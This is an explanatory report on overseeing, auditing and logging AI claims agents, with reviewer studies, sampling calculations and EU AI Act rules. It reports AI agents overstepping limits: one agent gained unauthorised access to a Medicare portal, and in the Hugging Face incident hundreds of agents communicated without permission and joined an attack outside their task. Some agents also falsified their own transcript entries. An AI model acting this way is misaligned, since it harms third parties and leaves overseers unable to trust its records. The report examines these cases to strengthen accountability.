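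Green's argument doesn't show that the insurer would do better without reviewers. They stop 24 wrong decisions a day, which matters to the customers affected. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and opening that evidence to public review. A company could apply the first requirement to itself.

A reviewer can be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly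 by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

Each of the insurer's reviewers signs 18 wrong decisions a day. For each one, the audit trail records the reviewer's name and the time of approval, so it would score well on the responsibility measure that Nian and colleagues proposed. An auditor who checked only those details would blame the reviewer and overlook the manager who gave her 25 seconds per claim. To prevent this, the record also needs to show her workload that day, what the screen displayed, and whether she had the authority to refuse.

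Faas, Kerstan and colleagues summarise a test from Sterz and colleagues that helps decide how much responsibility a reviewer should bear for a decision she signs. An overseer is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of her own attention, and wants to do the job properly. The insurer's reviewer can change the outcome, but she can hardly learn enough in 25 seconds to recognise a problem, and by mid-afternoon she may not be in control of her attention. The head of claims, who set up the review this way, is more to blame than she is for most of those 36 errors.

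### How support tools change who feels responsible

When reviewers get tired, companies often give them more software, which may recommend an action or remove options it classifies as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how removing options affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject them all. In the last flight the drone crashed whatever they chose, and afterwards they rated how responsible they felt.

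People who had only one action to select felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. People with one option, which was correct on every flight until the last, also chose more accurately than the others, but cutting six options to four or two did not improve accuracy. Every group could reject, but fewer than 2 per cent of decisions were rejections.

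The paper is inconsistent on whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports no change between groups, while its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The participants were also novices in a simulation with nothing at stake. The researchers measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

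For the insurer, the nearest equivalent to the one-option screen is a page with a large "confirm" button and a "reject" link that nobody uses. A reviewer might feel little responsibility for what she confirms, while everyone else holds her responsible because her name is in the record. Adding a second button might not help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer pseudo-choices, which could leave people feeling responsible without real control. "Refer to a senior handler" is a pseudo-choice if the senior handler has a three-week backlog and the reviewer's manager counts referrals against her.

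### What helps a reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen possible remedies from research on automation and psychology. They did not test these remedies, and the evidence varies from one to the next.

One of the better-supported ideas is to have the reviewer look at the photographs and the policy and record "pay" or "refuse" before she sees the agent's decision. This prevents anchoring and leaves an independent opinion in the audit trail. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on the AI when it was wrong more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its review software by asking the reviewers may pick a less effective design.

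At five minutes per claim, the two reviewers could independently judge 168 claims a day, about 8 per cent of the total. The insurer would have to let the agent decide the rest alone, hire more people, or find a way to choose the claims that most need human review.

One way to choose what a person reviews is to place checkpoints before irreversible steps. The agent can fetch a policy or buy a weather report without asking, because neither does lasting harm. A refusal letter is harder to undo, since the customer may give up or pay for a new floor before anyone finds the mistake. Suppose the agent proposes to refuse 300 of the day's 2,000 claims. If the reviewer checked only those, she could spend 168 seconds on each instead of 25. If all 60 of the day's errors are wrong refusals, one in five of the decisions she checked would be wrong instead of one in 33, so she would have more reason to look.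 She would not see wrong payments, so the insurer would still need to sample them. The case for this design rests more on reasoning like this than on trials that count the errors people catch.

Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, so that they rest their attention and keep their skills. A reviewer might spend every Friday handling claims from the beginning, including phoning customers. The Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from rotation. The doctors in it already alternated between days with AI and days without it, and if AI did cause the fall in detection, alternating did not prevent it. Rotation would still put reviewers in touch with customers, which checking finished decisions on a screen does not.

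Interface changes can make checking an AI's work more bearable, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they help reviewers catch more errors. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

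In the ninth week the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other and message students. They also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said. The tutors most valued filtering, which let them concentrate on conversations worth reading, and sharing, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if the overseer never sees what her intervention changed. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new version, and the study measured their experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found.

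The insurer could act on the finding about impact at little cost. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the software could later show her whether the plumber's report proved her right and whether the engineers changed the agent as a result. The insurer should also stop rewarding reviewers for speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the agent's decisions are approved.

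### Measuring the review

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues observe that a routine approval "supplies no oversight at all". It can leave exactly the same record as a careful one, so the insurer has to measure the reviewing itself. Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures, which would work like this for the claims reviewers.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level, or difficult claims get no more time than easy ones | A reviewer can leave a claim open without reading it |
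| Override rate | Reviewers disagree with the agent less often towards the end of a shift | Over longer periods, the agent may have improved |
| Evidence opened | Reviewers approve large refusals without opening the photographs | Opening a photograph is not the same as examining it |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers approve claims that the insurer knows to be wrong | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted claims |

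The time a reviewer spends on each decision is the easiest measure to collect, and it can expose the worst cases. If ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna is right, it is enough to show that reviewers were not properly checking the claims. Longer review times are much weaker evidence that reviewers are checking properly.

The override rate is ambiguous even when the insurer measures it perfectly. Leaving aside decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake, catching 24 of 60 errors a day gives an override rate of 1.2 per cent. If the agent improves and makes only 30 errors a day, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, they still overturn 24 decisions. The rate remains 1.2 per cent, although the number of errors that get through has fallen from 36 to six. To tell these situations apart, the insurer needs to know how many errors the agent made.

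The insurer can estimate that number by planting errors. It could take 50 old refusals that it later reversed, remove anything that identifies them, and mix them into a month's work. The software would have to stop the letter from going out if a reviewer approved one of these refusals. If the reviewers caught 20, the estimated catch rate would be 40 per cent, but with only 50 claims the true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 per cent. With 400 planted refusals and the same estimate, the range would narrow to about 35 to 45 per cent. The estimate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. The old refusals were reversed after customers complained, so they may be more obvious than errors that nobody has noticed.

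The insurer can check for wrong decisions by having an experienced handler decide a random sample of approved claims again, without seeing the agent's answer or the reviewer's. At five minutes each, checking 200 claims a month would take about 17 hours. If the example's figures were right, the handler would find three or four wrong decisions.

Both methods depend on agreement about what counts as wrong. The tutors, for example, gave the assistant contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, and that someone in the organisation has to choose the standard and take responsibility for the choice. If two experienced handlers disagree about whether a brown-edged stain indicates a slow leak, the insurer has to settle this before it can say that a reviewer missed anything.

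Measuring reviewers is also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may reuse the data to judge individual performance. That would be unfair, because 50 planted claims leave only 25 per reviewer, too few to judge one person fairly. It would also make the measure less reliable, because reviewers who fear a bad score learn to raise it, for instance by overturning anything that looks like a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. If the reviewers keep catching only 40 per cent, the insurer should give them fewer claims, and until the figure improves it shouldn't reassure customers by telling them that a person checked the decision.

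## What must an organisation do with its records?

The public sources on AI agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined often described how a system traces its actions, but rarely how anyone could repair or challenge a wrong action. Only one source clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

Only two of the 63 sources clearly described recovery, partly because the coding rules were strict. Another 38 touched on recovery and 28 on contestation without enough detail to count. Recovery had to undo or compensate for an effect on the outside world, so retrying a failed task did not qualify. A feedback form counted as clear contestation only if the source also described how someone would review the complaint. One person did most of the coding, and the paper gives no estimate of how far a second coder would have agreed. The counts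 also leave out controls that companies keep private.

The functions that Shi and DiFranzo rarely found require both software and people with time and authority. For the hypothetical insurer, this work starts with listing what it has automated and ends with paying the customers it wrongly refused.

### Listing the systems and naming an owner

An organisation can audit only the AI systems it knows it uses. A state audit highlighted New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson responded that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are using more tools or reporting them better, and self-reporting alone can't show which.

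The insurer can compare what its departments report with invoices, software purchases and network traffic to AI companies. The document-reading service would appear in the invoices even if the claims department thought of it as a scanner. Each inventory entry should give the task, the claims it covers, the version, the suppliers, the start date and a named owner.

Ownership means little unless the owner can act, so the insurer also needs to write down who may decide what.

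| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Let the agent refuse claims up to €5,000 | Head of claims, with compliance's approval |
| Change the agent's instructions | Claims manager proposes, compliance approves |
| Stop the agent | Head of claims, compliance or the engineer on call, each acting alone |
| Restart it | Head of claims and compliance together |
| Read any record about the agent | Internal audit, without asking the claims department |

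Stopping the agent is deliberately easier than restarting it, so that an engineer who sees 200 identical refusals at 3 a.m. can stop it without first waking two managers.

The table follows a division common in financial companies, called the "three lines": operation, risk control and audit. Operation is the claims department, which runs the agent and is responsible for its results. Risk control is the compliance staff, who set limits, approve exceptions and watch for breaches. Audit examines the work of both and reports to the board, so that the head of claims can't suppress a finding. The arrangement fails when people check their own work. If compliance had proposed the target of reducing payouts by 8 per cent, for example, its approval would be a very weak check. A firm with ten employees can't staff three departments, but it can have someone outside claims choose and read the sample of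 decisions.

### Approving changes before they reach customers

On 26 January the insurer's head of compliance approved instruction set 31, which contained the 8 per cent target. Recording the approver's name and the time would satisfy the rule that a second person must approve changes, but it wouldn't show that the approver knew what the change would do.

The insurer could have found out by running the old and new instructions on the same 1,500 past claims. Suppose the agent refused 225 under the old instructions and 285 under the new ones. A handler could read the 60 extra refusals in about five hours. If 12 were claims for burst pipes, the head of compliance would know that the target was causing the agent to refuse valid claims. A few of the 60 might be due to random variation, which repeated runs would reveal.

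The insurer should require this for any change, including a supplier's update to its model, that could alter an outcome, raise a limit or send personal data somewhere new. It would be excessive for a change to the greeting in a letter. In an emergency, the engineer on call can make a change alone, but the software should reverse it after a day unless a second person has approved it.

### How many decisions to check

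Tests before launch can't anticipate every claim, so someone also has to check a regular sample of live decisions. If a share p of decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs this to be no more than 5 per cent:

`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

For an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 cases.

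| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 3% | 99 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

If all 299 decisions are correct, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But this insurer could still be making nearly 20 wrong decisions a day. The calculation assumes that the handler who rechecks the claims recognises every error. If she recognises only 80 per cent of them, the auditor needs 373 cases.

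If the insurer spreads the 299 cases over a month, it will check about ten a day. At an error rate of 3 per cent, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error within ten days. By then the agent would have sent about 600 wrong letters, compared with 2,520 if the insurer waited six weeks for a complaint, as in the earlier example. The engineers could then investigate the error, though one error doesn't prove a pattern.

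The auditor should draw the sample from the payment system's list of claims, because the agent's own log may omit some. The handler should work from the original evidence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker with the same evidence as the agent can miss the same things. If the document-reading service dropped the heading "Bathroom" from the old note about damp, a handler who read only the returned text could make the same mistake as the agent.

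Random samples are poor at finding harm to small groups. Suppose 40 of the day's 2,000 claims come from customers who write in a minority language, and the agent gets 10 per cent of these wrong. That is four errors a day, or 0.2 per cent of all decisions. A random sample of 299 would include about six of these claims and would have only a 45 per cent chance of including any of the errors. If it did include one, the auditor would see a single bad decision and probably wouldn't connect it with the language.

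With a targeted sample, the auditor needs only 29 claims from this group for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. To get 29 by random sampling, the auditor would have to check about 1,450 claims, which would take 121 hours instead of two and a half. The auditor would need more than 29 to show that the agent treats the group worse than other customers. The insurer has to suspect a problem before it can choose the group, so it should ask handlers, customer organisations and the people who answer complaints where to look.

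### Internal audit

A company can sample decisions to check whether they are wrong, and use an internal audit to examine whether it should have automated the task in this way at all. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a method for doing such an audit before launch. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

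During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it may affect and which principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from groups the system could harm. At the insurer, the auditors could ask at this stage what happens to a family that can't afford a new floor while it waits for an appeal.

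Mapping means finding out who built the system and how its parts fit together. The auditors interview staff, because choices that each seemed sensible can produce a bad result together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists how each part could fail, what would follow and which failures matter most. One entry for the claims agent might read "An old note about another room enters the prompt, so a valid claim is refused and the customer is unlikely to know why".

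The auditors then collect the documents they need, such as descriptions of the training data and earlier test results. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it. In one worked example, a photo booth takes a picture when it detects a smile. The detector's dataset looked fairly balanced by gender, with 58.1 per cent women, but 77.8 per cent of the people in it were 45 or younger. An auditor who checked only gender would have missed that older people might have trouble with the booth.

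In the testing stage, the auditors check the system for the risks they have ranked. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and decide what has to change. Raji and colleagues intend that an audit can end a project, and they describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Internal auditors can see training data, design documents and colleagues' reasoning, while outsiders often see only a system's outputs. But the method judges a system largely by the company's declared principles. If the insurer's principles covered efficiency but not wrongful refusals, the agent might pass the audit. Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented clients, so the paper doesn't show whether it prevents harm in a real company. They also warn that checklists can become box-ticking, and suggest asking engineers to describe how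 they assessed a risk instead of asking whether they did.

### Investigating an incident

An organisation discovers incidents sooner if someone looks at its records. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

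| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June, so it counts 84 days between the access and the email.

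OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the review was prompted partly by a separate break-in in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence must have been in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days before anyone recognised it, and another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the agency. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication, for security reasons. That may justify a delay in telling the public, but it doesn't explain the delay in telling the organisation whose system the agent had entered.

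The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

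The insurer should record when an incident happened, when someone noticed it, when the insurer told those affected and when it finished the repair. A single figure for "response time" could fail to show that nobody looked for two months. The insurer also needs to preserve evidence before it repairs anything, since the document-reading service deletes its copies after 30 days.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much outsiders can learn from records. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700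 joined the attack. The investigators also established the order of the main events and which models took part. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

To test whether their records were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. The insurer could use the same method by picking 100 refusal letters from the postal company's list and looking for each in its own log.

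The records had gaps that better logging could have avoided. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them and had only 20 exact times to check the estimates against. Resets of the agents' software environments had removed parts of many transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The falsified entries are a reason to keep the recorder outside the agent's control.

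Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They found no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have detected one. An organisation that keeps more records than people can read may have to trust an AI system to audit those records.

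### Appeal and repair

The customer with the ruined kitchen floor should be able to get her money without an investigation. She needs to know that an AI system made the decision, which reference number to quote, who is responsible and where to send the plumber's report. Shi and DiFranzo observe that different people need different views of the same record. An engineer may need the full trace, while the customer needs only the part that concerns her. Putting the same identifier on both views ties the explanation she receives to the record of what the system did.

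A handler who had no part in the refusal should then decide the claim again from the photographs and the plumber's report, before looking at the agent's answer. The handler must have the power to pay without asking the claims manager whose target the payment would affect. The reply should include reasons and arrive by a stated date. If the handler agrees with the refusal, the reply should also include details of where the customer can take the complaint next.

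Paying the €4,200 may not undo all the effects of the refusal. The claim is still marked "refused" in the file, and the insurer may have passed the refusal on to a database it shares with other insurers. The customer may have borrowed money to replace the floor. Shi and DiFranzo note that one system can reverse an action after another has already sent a message about it. The insurer therefore needs to trace everywhere the refusal was sent, correct each copy, and compensate for anything it can't reverse.

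A successful appeal is also evidence about other people's claims. Suppose the handler finds that the note about the bathroom misled the agent. The insurer can search its decision records for every refusal under instruction set 31 in which the agent received an old note about damp. If there are 240, a handler can decide them again in 20 hours, and the insurer can pay customers who were wrongly refused but never complained. Finding such cases is the main practical benefit of detailed records. Under Robodebt, the department corrected the debts that the tribunal set aside but kept using the same method on everyone else.

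### Outside auditors and who pays them

An insurer that investigates itself may not want to find 240 wrongful refusals, which is one reason to use outside auditors. New York City has tried to make such audits routine with Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

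The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Because the violations were only potential and the companies may not be typical, the figures don't give a general rate of non-compliance, but they do suggest that the city was missing most of the problems in the companies it reviewed.

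The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the comptroller's findings republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog. From outside, an employer that ignores the law looks much like one that doesn't use AI, so a rejected applicant has no reason to complain. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

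Even an employer that complies may learn little from the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if this is disclosed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data among the problems they met. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more demanding audits, but their concern is reasonable because even a careful calculation can't correct for applicants who are missing from the data.

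The audited company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports serious bias may lose next year's contract, and a company that dislikes one auditor's approach can hire another. More lenient auditors may then get more work, even if none of them is dishonest.

METR's investigation shows that refusing a fee doesn't remove all of this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credit for the analysis. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected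 some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. An investigation like that would address the questions METR could not ask, but it would take longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR as saying that a full investigation, including the root causes in training, could take weeks or months. A quick, narrow report followed by a fuller one would probably serve the public better than either alone.

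The insurer can reduce the conflict of interest even where no statute requires an outside audit. The board should hire the auditor for a fixed term that the head of claims can't cut short. The auditor should draw the sample, publish the method in advance and list any records the insurer refused to hand over. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax audits, which found that a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to make companies respect the results.

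### Storage, staff time and the surveillance of workers

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each claim needs 20 megabytes, mostly for photographs, the insurer adds 40 gigabytes a day, or about 14,600 a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's records would cost around €290 a month. Security, backups and searches would add to this.

Staff time costs more. Reviewing a random sample of 299 claims and targeted samples of 29 from each of five groups would take about 37 hours a month. Appeals, change tests and internal audits would add to that, but the total would still be modest compared with the 167 hours that handlers would need to review a single day's claims. An insurer that says it can't afford to sample its agent's decisions is therefore hard to believe.

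Logging also has a drawback for the people whose work it records, because managers can reuse the insurer's audit trail and its measurements of reviewers to judge individual performance.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Their title refers to how organisations rearrange work so that they can record it, and to the effects that follow. Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful and more serious about documentation.

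But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One said that people had changed information en masse to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would expose such edits, but it wouldn't stop people from entering misleading information in the first place. Another respondent said that some employees "became depressed and less focused". Only 18 saw the reuse of data for other purposes as a concern, even though a system built for audits can easily become a tool for monitoring staff.

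Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less. The 23 who reported resistance were saying that it had occurred somewhere in their organisation, not that 23 per cent of employees had resisted. The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, so resistance to logs of AI agents could be more or less common.

More monitoring can make records less reliable. Chappidi and colleagues describe employees who met attendance rules by tapping their cards at the office door and leaving soon afterwards. Amazon responded to this by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant tracking departures as well as arrivals. If the insurer counts the photographs each handler opens, handlers could open them without examining them, and the log would then record checks that never happened.

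The insurer can limit this by deciding what each record is for before collecting it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend restricting access by role, setting retention periods and extracting only the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. Auditors investigating a particular claim might see individual handlers' times, while managers see only team averages. The system should log who looks up a handler's records, and handlers should be able to see that log. They should also help decide what the insurer collects, since they know which entries would describe their work accurately and which would only encourage people to click.

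## What does the law require companies to record, keep and explain?

European law requires few of the records that the insurer would need to explain its refusal of the €4,200 claim. The EU AI Act's detailed logging rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and the claims agent is probably not one. The insurer's main duties to this customer come from data protection and insurance law.

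### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The first covers AI systems that are products regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as medical devices, or components that keep such products safe, if the product needs an independent check before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits.

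Annex III covers AI in insurance only where it assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that home insurance is not covered. They also exclude claims management in health insurance, on the grounds that checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing a person's risk or setting a premium. The agent would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if it refused health insurance claims instead of home insurance claims. The guidelines are a draft and don't bind the courts, but on home insurance they follow the plain wording of the Annex.

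This boundary is hard to justify by harm, since an insurer's refusal to pay a hospital bill can hurt a patient more than a higher premium would. The Commission accepts that claims decisions may affect how people benefit from their health insurance, but still excludes them.

The EU AI Act might not have applied to Robodebt either. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and Robodebt was meant to reclaim them. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule.

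The insurer could still have a high-risk system in its claims department. Annex III covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, and under the draft guidelines this applies even if the results don't affect pay or working hours. An AI tool that rated the insurer's reviewers on their speed and override rates would probably need logs and human oversight, while the agent whose refusals they review would not. A tool that pointed out possible mistakes only to the reviewer, not to her manager, would normally fall outside this high-risk category.

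### How little Article 12 specifies

If the company also sold health insurance and built an AI system to price it, that system would be high-risk and Article 12 would apply. Under the current text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

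The article lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

Article 12 doesn't mention the rule applied, the instructions in force, the reasons for a decision or the person who approved a change. Other articles cover some of this. For example, the provider must document the system's design and testing and keep that documentation for ten years. But the documentation describes the system in general, so a company could have all of it and still be unable to reconstruct a decision about a particular customer.

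The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 gives more detail on AI logging, and a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the Act. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises both drafts as they stood in December 2025. Under the ISO draft, three things trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries include error messages and their severity, failed operations, retries, escalations, recovery steps, times and component identifiers, plus users' identities where privacy permits. EN 18229-1 adds that the events to log must be chosen through risk management and that the instructions for use must explain the logs.

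Following the ISO draft would have improved the insurer's log. Under the draft, the log should have included the filter's rejection of the first refusal letter, which was a failed operation, and the reworded letter, which was a retry. But most of the information it lists helps an engineer diagnose a fault. The draft also leaves the format open, and VDE's summary of the required entries doesn't include who approved an instruction.

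Neither standard was final by June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the ISO standard, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists it as a final draft. The European standard matters more in law because, once the EU formally accepts it, a provider that follows it can presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Until then, providers have to decide for themselves which events are "relevant".

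### Oversight, retention and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could argue that 25 seconds a claim isn't adequate support, but would have to rely on the law's general wording.

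Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If these rules had applied to the refusal on 10 February, the minimum period would have ended on 10 August, but customers in the earlier example had a year to complain. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months may often be too short. Banks and insurers subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

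Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", so the duty might not have covered the text that the document-reading service returned, which was on the supplier's servers. Article 25 of the Act, which the EU strengthened in 2026, partly addresses this gap. The new text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. An insurer whose system isn't high-risk has to negotiate for the same help without this legal backing.

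Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86, which covers most Annex III systems, gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The insurer could have to explain a refusal to sell someone health cover, but probably not a refusal to pay for a floor.

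The right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the 2026 amendment didn't move that date. But the amendment did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems, so people may be unable to use the right until that definition takes effect.

### Was the EU right to delay?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amendment, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) notes that implementation was "visibly off track" by late 2025, when the Commission proposed a conditional delay. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which lets companies plan.

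The legislators gave their reasons for the delay in the amendment's recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Standards, guidance and the national authorities that would apply the rules were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the legislators thought justified. The state of the logging standards supports this reasoning, because a provider that built a logging system on its own reading of Article 12 two months before the rules were due to start could have had to rebuild it to match the standard.

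The argument for postponement is weaker for duties that don't need a technical standard. A deployer can tell people that it uses AI to make decisions about them, and can keep its existing logs for six months. The EU could have let these duties start on time and postponed only the technical requirements. Its data protection authorities had expressed concern about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026.

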